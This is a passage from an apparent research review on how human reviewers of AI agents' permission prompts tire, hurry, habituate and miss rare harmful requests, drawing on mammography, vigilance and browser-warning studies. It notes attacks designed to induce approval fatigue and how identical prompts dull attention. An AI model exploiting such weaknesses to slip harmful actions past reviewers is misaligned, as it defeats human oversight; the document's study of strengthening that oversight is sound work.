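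Other simplifications affect the size of the result. The model assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, that reviewers never take breaks, and that a trivial request is as tiring as a difficult one. Turan claims only that too much escalation can reduce safety, not that the percentages would hold in practice. The 64% optimum therefore does not show how many actions a real guard should escalate.

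If reviewers tire in this way, their fatigue is also a security weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to induce approval fatigue.

### Sharing decisions with experts who tire or run out of time

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to research on learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to leave to an AI and which to pass to a human expert. Most of this research assumes that the expert is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in a system called FALCON.

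FALCON's simulated experts improve during a short warm-up and then decline along an S-shaped curve. After ρ cases, an expert's accuracy during the decline is:

*w*(ρ) = *w*_base + (*w*_peak − *w*_base) / (1 + exp(*k*(ρ − *m*)))

Accuracy falls from near its peak toward a minimum, *w*_base. The decline is steepest at *m* cases, and *k* sets how abrupt it is. The count ρ rises by one when the system passes a case to the expert and stays the same when the AI decides. The system can therefore learn to save a fresh expert for difficult cases and rely on the AI once the expert is tired.

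Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on a set of everyday images, averaging accuracy over different divisions of the work between human and AI. With experts who hardly tired, FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.8 percentage points. The lead grew to 3.8 points under normal fatigue and 5.0 under rapid fatigue. Sharing the work beat both the human alone and the AI alone when experts tired, but not when they stayed accurate.

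These experts were simulated too, even in a check that modeled their decline on a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films. FALCON still performed best in that check. Its tired experts choose at random among the wrong answers, whereas Turan's reviewers err only by approving something dangerous. Turan's model seems closer to the concern about permission prompts, though a tired reviewer might also reject safe requests.

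A fixed limit on the number of cases each reviewer handles is a simpler way to represent scarce attention. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that divides suspected bank fraud cases among analysts and an AI. DeCCaF estimates who is most likely to judge each case correctly, gives more weight to costly errors, and finds the best assignment that respects everyone's daily limit. In tests with nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

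DeCCaF's analysts are as accurate on their last case as on their first, so the model can't show that a reviewer would do better with fewer cases, though it can show that a team has too few reviewers. Such a shortage is a real problem for coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that a system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week. Reading them at 15 minutes each would occupy about eight people full time.

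Reviewing fewer cases can be better even if nobody tires. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from photographs, assuming that doctors had a fixed amount of effort to divide among cases. Doctors alone made errors in about 5.5% of cases and an algorithm alone in 4%. Giving the algorithm the cases it handled well and spreading the doctors' effort over the rest reduced errors to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from having several doctors look at each remaining photograph.

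A single reviewer with one hour faces a similar choice. If a guard removes three-quarters of the requests, the reviewer can read each remaining one for four times as long, which doubles d′ in the drift-diffusion model. Finding that it is best to review only some requests would therefore not prove that reviewers tire, since a shortage of time can lead to the same result.

### Evidence against a steady decline

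The largest study of mammogram readers casts doubt on the fatigue curves. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analyzed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. Cancer detection did not measurably fall over 200 consecutive cases. The experts' time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because there were fewer false alarms.

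Given the statistical uncertainty, the odds of detection could have fallen by up to about 20% over 200 cases. An 80% fall, as in Turan's simulation, is far outside that range. An earlier Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss found a 5% relative drop in cancers detected over the first 100 cases, a smaller effect than the 1997 curve.

Unlike typical reviewers of AI plans, mammogram readers are specialists who set their own pace and choose their own breaks, and in England a second expert examines every case. A developer's attention might decline much faster when an agent is stalled and a deadline is near. Still, cancer was about as rare in this study as harm is in the 1% examples above, so long runs of harmless cases do not necessarily cause a large loss of detection on their own.

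### Testing for an optimum below full review

Turan proposes measuring the fatigue curve in real reviewers. Some experiments on agent approvals have recorded a catch rate that falls during a session. Such a decline would support the curve, but it would not be enough to support the optimum, which also depends on how well the guard selects requests.

A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to three groups and give each group the same stream of agent actions and the same guard. The guard would escalate perhaps a quarter of the actions to one group, 60% to another and all of them to the third. The researchers would plant harmful actions at random points and count all that got through, including those the guard allowed to run. They would also have to count false rejections. If the fewest harmful actions got through in the 60% group, that would confirm an optimum below full review under those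 conditions. If the group that saw everything did best even after hours of work, that would count against such an optimum, at least for that guard.

Repeating the test with the same reading time per request in every group could show whether fatigue was responsible. If the 60% group's advantage disappeared, that would point to a shortage of time, and if it persisted, that would point to declining attention.

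A workplace with no known accidents would not refute the theory. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets past them. A trial needs many planted harmful actions. To reliably distinguish a group that lets through 42% of harmful actions from one that lets through 57%, each group would need to judge about 170 of them, or more if each reviewer judges several. If 1% of proposals are harmful, each group would have to review about 17,000 proposals. Planting harmful actions more often would avoid most of that work, but it may also make reviewers read more carefully.

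## Laboratory experiments on hurried and monotonous checking

A long approval session combines several conditions that might weaken judgment: little time for each request, few harmful requests, and hours of repetition. Psychologists have mostly studied these conditions separately, in tasks much simpler than judging a plan, such as finding an object in an X-ray image or watching the hand of a clock.

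### Judging AI advice in a hurry

Experiments that instruct people to be either fast or careful produce the speed–accuracy tradeoff described earlier. Hurrying also makes people less accurate at judgments that require knowledge and reading. In *The PERFORM Study*, 24 medical residents answered 73.2% of questions about clinical cases correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. The timed questions were somewhat harder, and adjusting for that raises the timed score to 56.5%.

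The residents had to work out each answer themselves. People advised by an AI can instead accept its advice when time is short.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people reject wrong AI advice more often when they have more time. The researchers showed 47 online workers an AI's prediction of whether a student would pass a class, then gave them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to make their own. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, creating an error that a trained participant could detect. Participants rejected this wrong advice 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The size of the effect is uncertain because each person saw only two such cases at each time limit, but the upward trend was statistically significant.

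In the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had, although the AI was wrong in a quarter of those cases too. Extra time seems to have helped people catch only the errors they knew enough to recognize.

A second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people, makes extra time look less useful. It included cases in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction. Given 25 seconds, people got 61.8% of these cases right without advice, but only 37.5% when they saw the AI's wrong answer. People who saw the wrong answer and had about 18 seconds did almost as well (36.4%). Accuracy rose to 43.8% in a group that had 25 seconds and also saw a label marking the AI's confidence as low. The label may account for most of this gain, but no group saw it without the extra time, so the experiment can't show whether the label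 would have helped on its own.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used logic puzzles in which participants chose medicines for sick aliens. All the necessary rules were on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. The researchers assigned 316 people to work for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with one that recommended a minute per puzzle. Accuracy in the table gives half credit for a second-best medicine.

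| Help from the AI | Seconds per puzzle (no timer / timer) | Accuracy (no timer / timer) | Agreement with wrong or second-best advice (no timer / timer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 / 44 | 66% / 51% | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 76 / 41 | 77% / 74% | 41% / 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79 / 55 | 79% / 76% | 36% / 44% |
| A random mix of the three | 76 / 54 | 73% / 73% | 50% / 44% |

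Time pressure clearly increased agreement with bad advice when people saw the advice from the start. If each piece of bad advice had been a harmful proposal, people would have caught 41% of the proposals under time pressure, down from 59% without it. The increase in agreement was smaller and less certain when people had to answer first, and it did not appear in the mixed group.

Average accuracy barely changed for people with advice but dropped sharply for those without it. A hurried person can therefore do better overall by relying on an AI that is usually right, even though they catch fewer of its errors.

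An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues found no significant effect of time pressure on agreement with bad advice. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and agreement was 56% with the timer and 51% without. Participants who had worked against the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, which would have hidden part of the difference. If reviewers of AI plans behave the same way, a deadline could keep affecting their approvals after it has passed.

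Whether people form their own view before they see the AI's seems to matter a great deal. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw the AI's answer and could then revise. Cutting the time for revision usually made people rely on the AI less. Time pressure may favor whichever answer people already have. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter time hurt the performance of people without an automated aid and of those who got the aid's advice before the inspection, but not of those who got it afterward. A reviewer who receives a finished plan sees the AI's answer first, which is the less favorable order.

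Relying more on automation can also improve performance. In a simulated drone task, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found that hurried participants depended more on an automated aid for spotting targets, and that their results improved when the aid was highly reliable and got worse when it wasn't. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone.

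### Who gives in to wrong advice

Most of these participants were amateurs at an unfamiliar task, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, and did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

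The researchers counted how often experts whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinically important 25% mark followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. But in those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all images, the experts also moved further toward the AI's estimate when hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it, the average was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

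Time pressure therefore made these experts rely on the AI slightly more, but did not measurably increase the number of reversals. There were only 38 reversals, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. Experts also often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, so some reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. No group did the second round without advice, so it is unclear how many.

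The more experienced professionals relied less on the AI, but experience offers only partial protection, even without a deadline. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops are much larger than any that time pressure caused in the experiments above.

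People with equal experience also differ in how readily they accept bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would agree with bad advice in the second half of a session from people's behavior in the first half, but personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who relied heavily on the AI scored 55% when they saw its advice at once and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way, so requiring every reviewer to answer first would slow some people down for little benefit.

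The stakes may also change how people use their time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants made diagnoses with AI support, and those in the high-stakes group took longer. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to adopt the AI's answer when it was right. The link between time and resisting wrong advice disappeared in the high-stakes group. Participants chose their own pace, so the results can't show that taking longer caused these differences.

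Experiments on programming are only beginning. *Offloading Score* (2026) had 40 people build web applications with any AI tools they liked, half in one hour and half in four. But the experiment was designed to validate a measure of reliance on AI, on the assumption that hurry increases reliance. The measure does not count how many of the AI's errors people catch.

### Why people miss rare targets

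In the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues and by Swaroop and colleagues, about 40% of the AI's advice was wrong or second-best. Harmful proposals are probably much rarer in ordinary work with an agent, and rarity itself affects how people check.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. People searching for tools in artificial images of packed bags missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs in many kinds of search. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners,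 and in drivers looking out for road hazards.

One explanation is that people raise their decision threshold when targets are rare. Raising it is partly reasonable, since the best threshold is higher then. When Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later put targets in 98% of the bags, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity hardly changed.

Searchers may also give up too soon when targets are rare. They become quicker to answer that nothing is there, and may stop before looking at the part of the image that contains the target. Early quitting can't be the whole explanation, because forcing people to respond more slowly didn't improve detection in work reviewed in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early quitting doesn't cause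 the misses in displays that change while people watch.

Some misses are motor errors: after hundreds of "no" answers, a person may press the "no" key before noticing that this image is different. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation for some circumstances. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let participants correct their previous answer, which removed most of the effect in a simple search task. When Wolfe's group then allowed corrections with more difficult images of luggage, people still missed rare targets. An undo button might therefore help a developer who clicks "approve" by reflex and notices at once, but not one who never saw the problem.

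Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the images. They concluded that people missed the rarer targets mainly because their minds wandered. If they are right, the threshold is only part of the problem, since someone who is thinking about something else isn't weighing the evidence.

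The explanations suggest different remedies, but few have worked. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having two people search together and showing several targets in one image. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right. This also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets among the images did not improve sensitivity more than screening each image twice.

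These findings mean that a catch rate from an experiment with many harmful proposals is probably too optimistic for reviewers of AI plans. A developer who rejects half of the bad plans when 40% of plans are bad may reject a much smaller share when only 1% are. The size of the drop is hard to say, because spotting a tool in a picture takes seconds and little knowledge, while a dangerous step in a plan may look ordinary until the reviewer works out what it would do. It is also unclear whether the effects of hurry and rarity add up, since the experiments on AI advice did not vary both.

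### Watching for hours

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face, one small step per second. Observers had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps instead of one, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour of a two-hour session and about 26% in the second. The miss rate then stayed roughly level.

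This fall in detection during a long, monotonous watch for rare events is called the vigilance decrement. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* cites work in which the decrement occurred even when people could correct their answers, so slips of the hand do not fully explain it.

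Psychologists disagree about the cause. Resource-depletion theories hold that watching closely takes effort and uses up a limited mental supply faster than the person can restore it. Underload theories hold that the task demands too little, so the mind drifts. Early underload theories treated the problem as falling arousal, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that they couldn't explain why people find such dull tasks tiring and stressful. Later versions based on mind wandering explain this better, because keeping one's thoughts on something boring may itself take effort.

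Both sides of the dispute predict a falling detection rate, so observing one can't settle it. Making each item more demanding would be more informative. Performance should then decline faster if attention is being used up, and more slowly if people are bored. The results depend on the type of task. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes a classification by Parasuraman and Davies in which the demands of the task determine whether performance declines, how soon, and by how much.

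The answer would matter for the design of approval systems. A reviewer whose attention is depleted needs breaks and fewer requests. A bored reviewer might do better with more varied work or a more active role, and could do worse with fewer requests.

### A trial in English breast screening

Mammogram readers seem likely to show a vigilance decrement, because they examine long series of images in which cancer is rare. In England, two readers examine each case, and they would normally work through a batch in the same order. If both become less alert, both readings may be worse for the women at the end of the batch. If one reader reversed the order, every woman would get at least one reading from someone fairly fresh.

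Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial involving about 1.2 million women and 360 readers. In their protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the main outcome was the cancer detection rate. They also predicted that the two readers would disagree more often when working in opposite orders, because they would tire on different cases.

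The results appeared in *JAMA* in 2016. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The difference of 0.01 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.04. The readers disagreed about equally often in the two groups.

The trial's main outcome is a weak test of whether mammogram readers lose vigilance. Suppose each reader's chance of noticing a cancer fell steadily from 85% at the start of a batch to 65% at the end, that their misses were independent, and that a cancer counted as found if either reader noticed it. Two readers working in the same order would then find 93.4% of cancers, and two working in opposite orders would find 94.1%. That would raise the overall detection rate by about 0.006 percentage points, which is too small a difference to detect even in a trial this large. If each reader's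 chance instead fell from 100% to 20%, using opposite orders would add about 0.12 points, well outside the confidence interval.

One alert reader is not always enough to get a woman recalled, because the service settles disagreements by arbitration. In records of 401,682 women, *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports that first readers wanted to recall 3.90% of women who had been screened before and second readers 3.61%, but only 3.01% were ultimately recalled. If arbitration sometimes overrules the only reader who saw a real cancer, the benefit of reversing the order changes again.

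The later analysis of the same mammogram readers, described in the previous section, is stronger evidence. Its results were consistent with a drop of at most about 20% in the odds of detection. In Mackworth's test, the odds dropped by about half within an hour, and the analysis would have shown a decline that large.

The laboratory decrement is real, but it does not always appear when people look for rare events for a long time. Mackworth's observers had to notice a brief movement at a pace they couldn't control, whereas a mammogram stays in view until the reader moves on, a difference that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasizes. Batches in this trial were also short, typically about 35 cases.

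The trial doesn't test the effects of rarity or hurry. Cancer was equally rare in both groups, so its rarity could have made readers miss many cancers from the first case to the last, whatever the order of the cases. Neither group worked against a countdown.

A plan or permission prompt, like a mammogram, normally stays on the screen until the reviewer responds. Mackworth's results are therefore a poor guide to how quickly reviewers' performance will decline. They would be more relevant to someone watching an agent's actions scroll past in auto mode, where a harmful command may run before the observer notices it.

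## Experiments on security warnings and consent dialogs

Security warnings resemble permission prompts more closely than radar screens or mammograms do, because they interrupt something the user wanted to do and usually disappear after a click or two. Researchers have studied how people respond to these warnings in brain scanners, in online experiments and on millions of people's own computers.

### How researchers measure habituation

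Tired people respond less to everything, so a weakening response alone does not establish habituation. A habituated response should also recover at least partly after a break, and a noticeably different stimulus should revive it. The usual explanation for habituation is that the brain keeps a model of what it has already seen. When a new warning matches the model, people rely on memory and look less closely.

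Many early studies only inferred habituation from people ignoring warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists several, including one in which 81% of participants ignored a download warning. Over half of those participants later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Such self-reports are weak evidence, since people may not know why they overlooked something.

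Brain imaging measures habituation more directly. Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people as they repeatedly viewed the same images, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the visual areas fell sharply for security warnings and less sharply for pictures of ordinary software. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a large drop as early as the second exposure. Both groups concluded that biology plays a large part in habituation, and the first argued that laziness and carelessness are not to blame. But less visual activity doesn't necessarily mean a worse decision, since someone may recognize a familiar warning at a glance and still heed it.

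Vance and colleagues extended the scanning to five consecutive days and tracked eye movements during the scans. Their 15 participants rated the severity of 40 different warnings, each shown four times a day for three seconds. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest were polymorphic, meaning that they changed appearance by gaining a warning symbol or a red background, jiggling, or growing larger. The researchers also mixed in new images every day to separate habituation from general tiredness.

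Participants' attention, measured by their eye movements, fell with repetition. The average number of fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes take in detail, dropped from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, it dropped by about 0.25 with each repetition, or roughly 0.75 between the first showing and the fourth. Participants regained 0.37 fixations overnight, about half of that loss, which was too little to prevent a decline over the week.

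The changing warnings held attention better. Within a day, fixations on them fell about a third more slowly than fixations on the unchanging warnings, but they recovered no better overnight. The brain scans supported both results.

### From looking less to obeying less

To study behavior, Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and told students that it belonged to someone else. Each weekday for three weeks, participants had to install and rank three apps from a list of ten. Before each installation, they saw the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and had tested them on this list. Participants who reviewed too many such apps risked losing course credit.

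The 102 students who completed at least half of the days saw an average of fewer than five warnings a day. At the start, they refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, and those who saw a changing design refused 76%. In a statistical model, each additional warning cut the odds of refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. A break of at least a day roughly doubled the odds of refusal, although that estimate is imprecise.

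The researchers assigned the designs at random, so this is strong evidence that appearance matters, but it is weaker evidence that habituation caused the whole decline. No participant was harmed by a risky app, so students in both groups could have learned that ignoring the warnings was harmless. They may also have grown bored with the assignment. Vance and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility but point out that the students with changing warnings had the same harmless experience and stayed more careful. Their argument applies to the gap between the groups, but not to the fall from 87% to 76% among students whose warnings kept changing.

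The analysis also covers only the risky apps, so it can't show whether people became worse at telling risky apps from safe ones or just more willing to install any app. Of the warnings, 37% listed a forbidden permission, a far higher rate than a developer is likely to see.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and an fMRI study in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. A user could become less attentive to warnings without having seen many of them. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two kinds of message apart. Making warnings look different, or making people respond to them differently, reduced the effect.

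### What people do with real browser warnings

If habituation made all warnings useless, nearly everyone would click through them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this using more than 25 million warnings shown in May and June 2013 to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage statistics with the browsers' makers. They calculated the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users bypassed to reach the page.

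| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may install harmful software) | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9% | 18% |
| SSL (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33% | 70% |

For five of the six warning types, users heeded most of the warnings they saw, so it is wrong to say that people ignore every warning. Earlier laboratory studies had found higher click-through rates, from 55% to 80%, for SSL warnings similar to Firefox's. In one of those studies, almost half of the participants said they had continued past the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

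It also makes sense that people bypassed SSL warnings more often than malware warnings. Malware and phishing warnings are almost always correct, but SSL warnings often result from a harmless mistake in a website's setup, which the browser usually can't distinguish from an attack. A person who bypasses most SSL warnings may therefore be right most of the time. Akhawe and Felt could not calculate a catch rate for SSL warnings because their data didn't identify the real attacks.

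The gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings is harder to explain. Firefox showed a picture of a policeman and required three clicks to continue, while Chrome required one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered much. Chrome's malware warning took more clicks than Firefox's and still had a higher click-through rate, and about 85% of the people who reached the last step of Firefox's SSL warning completed it. People may decide once and then click as many times as the warning requires.

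Part of the 37-point gap between Chrome's and Firefox's bypass rates comes from differences in which warnings were counted. Chrome didn't let users bypass SSL warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal, and left those warnings out of the rate. If users would always have heeded them, this could explain up to 15 points of the gap. Firefox could also save a user's decision to trust a site and stop showing the warning there. If someone turned back from one site but visited another nine times despite its faulty certificate, Firefox would record one bypass in two warnings, or 50%, while Chrome would record nine in ten, or 90%, for the same visits.

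Repeated warnings may also have made Chrome users less attentive. The most common SSL error made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and users bypassed it 82% of the time. They bypassed the much rarer warning about an expired certificate 57% of the time. About half of the bypasses of the common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. But the common error appears on every visit to an affected site, so regular visitors may have recognized it and already decided that the site was safe, while an expired certificate is more likely to surprise them.

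Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, bypassed 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for those on Windows. Linux users face less malware, but that does not protect them from fake websites. Linux users bypassed Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did, so the results do not show that experts are generally careless. Still, developers' expertise does not guarantee that they will take prompts seriously.

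Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, using visual cues to promote the safe choice. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) reported in *Improving SSL Warnings* that substantially more people turned back when they saw the new version. The team did not achieve its other goal of making people understand the threat. Better compliance is useful when most warnings are correct, but it would be less help to a reviewer who has to separate a few harmful commands from many safe ones.

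### Forcing people to read the important part

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried to help users make that kind of distinction by designing "attractors", which draw attention to the one field of a dialog that matters for the decision. Some only highlighted the field. Others disabled the risky button until a few seconds had passed or the user had done something with the text, such as dragging the mouse across it or typing it out.

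The researchers hired online workers to review games and led them to a website that appeared to need Microsoft's Silverlight software. An imitation Windows dialog then asked for permission to install it. The dialog listed the publisher as Microsoft for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. Afterward, the researchers asked them to pick the publisher's name from a list. The table shows five of the twelve dialog designs. About 90 people saw each design with the fake name, and a similar number saw it with the real one.

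| Design | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the real publisher | Installed from the fake publisher and couldn't identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 32% |
| Moving highlight, then a delay | 69% | 40% | 15% |
| Moving highlight, then a mouse swipe | 68% | 33% | 21% |
| Typing out the publisher's name | 68% | 40% | 8% |

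With the ordinary dialog, people were almost as willing to install software from the fake publisher as from the real one. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 0.1, so the decision was close to a guess. The other designs in the table raised d′ to between 0.6 and 0.9 by making people much more likely to reject the fake publisher, while barely changing how often they rejected the real one. The groups are too small to rank the designs reliably, and some people who refused the genuine software may not have wanted it.

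The last column helps separate people who didn't notice the warning sign, the strange spelling of the publisher's name, from those who noticed it and didn't mind. A design that makes people read the name can't do much about the second group. Of the 53 people who installed the fake publisher's software from the ordinary dialog, 44 could not identify the publisher afterward, so most had apparently not noticed the spelling. When people had to type the name, only 8 of the 31 who installed the software could not identify the publisher. The other 23 had seen the strange spelling and continued anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said that their antivirus software would protect them.

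Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' second experiment shows how a delay can reduce dangerous approvals without improving judgment. A game asked participants for access either to a harmless website cookie or to every file on the computer. With a highlight and a five-second delay, 27% granted the dangerous request and 36% the harmless one. With a ten-second delay, these shares fell to 19% and 24%. Each group had only about 35 people, so the numbers are rough, but the drop in both shares looks more like a change in the decision threshold than a gain in sensitivity.

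These participants saw the dialog only once. To test the designs after repetition, the researchers asked other workers to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, the highlighted field showed how many dialogs they had answered. Later, it showed an instruction to choose a different button. Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog followed this instruction the first time it appeared. With the best of the designs that temporarily disabled the button, people were two to three times as likely to follow it. Yellow text, which had worked well in the first test, no longer seemed to help.

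That experiment had no low-repetition group, so it could not show how much attention people had lost. The same team (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues) added one the following year in a replication, *Harder to Ignore?*, and found that more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third when the dialog had no attractor. Some attractors also lost part of their effect, but two did not, and both of those forced people to interact with the text that changed. People can wait out a delay without reading, but it's difficult to type a word without looking at it.

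### Permission lists and consent dialogs

Paying attention to a warning is of limited use if people don't understand it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, users had to accept the whole list of what an app could access before they could install it. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know the lists existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions meant.

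Not all of this should be attributed to habituation. The researchers did not track anyone's attention over time, so they could not tell whether people had stopped noticing the list or had never noticed it. Others may have found the wording useless or wanted the app whatever permissions it required. These explanations apply less to the students in Vance and colleagues' experiment, who had passed a test on which permissions to refuse but still refused them less often over time.

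The company that designs a consent dialog often wants people to agree. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Fewer users agreed when the dialog had polite wording or buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary. Users agreed more often when the dialog resembled a software license agreement, which people must accept before they can install a program.

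Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of license agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. This fits the evidence that habituation spreads between similar messages. Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. People can see that they are free to refuse when a button describes participation as voluntary, but they might assume that the program won't work if they refuse a dialog that looks like a license. That difference could affect their choice the first time they saw the dialog.

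Later experiments on cookie banners, the notices in which websites ask to track their visitors, show how strongly a banner's design affects consent. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors interacted most with banners at the lower left of the screen. They were more willing to accept tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and preselected options also had a large effect on their choices. The researchers estimated that if websites left every option off by default, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to tracking by third parties.

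Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined consent notices on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements based on European law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the notice's first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on that page reduced it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice blocked the website or appeared in a banner made no difference to consent.

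Leaving out the button for refusing tracking makes refusal harder from the very first visit, so its effect is distinct from habituation. People who want to refuse must search for the option, and many won't think that worthwhile. Indifference can make the effect larger, since people with no strong preference will take the easiest option. To isolate habituation, an experimenter would have to keep the layout the same and vary how often people had seen it, as the replication by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did. To measure indifference, the experimenter would have to establish that people knew what they were accepting. An approval rate of 97% could reflect layout, habituation and indifference together, particularly if the "approve" button is already selected when the prompt appears.

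### Carrying these results over to permission prompts

Varying the content of prompts may not slow habituation much if they all look alike. In the app-store experiment, compliance fell to 55% when the frame stayed the same, even though the requested permissions changed. A coding agent's prompts vary more than most warnings do, since one may be for reading a file and the next for installing a package, but they usually appear in an identical box. The findings on generalization suggest that dozens of harmless requests could make people less attentive to a request to delete something.

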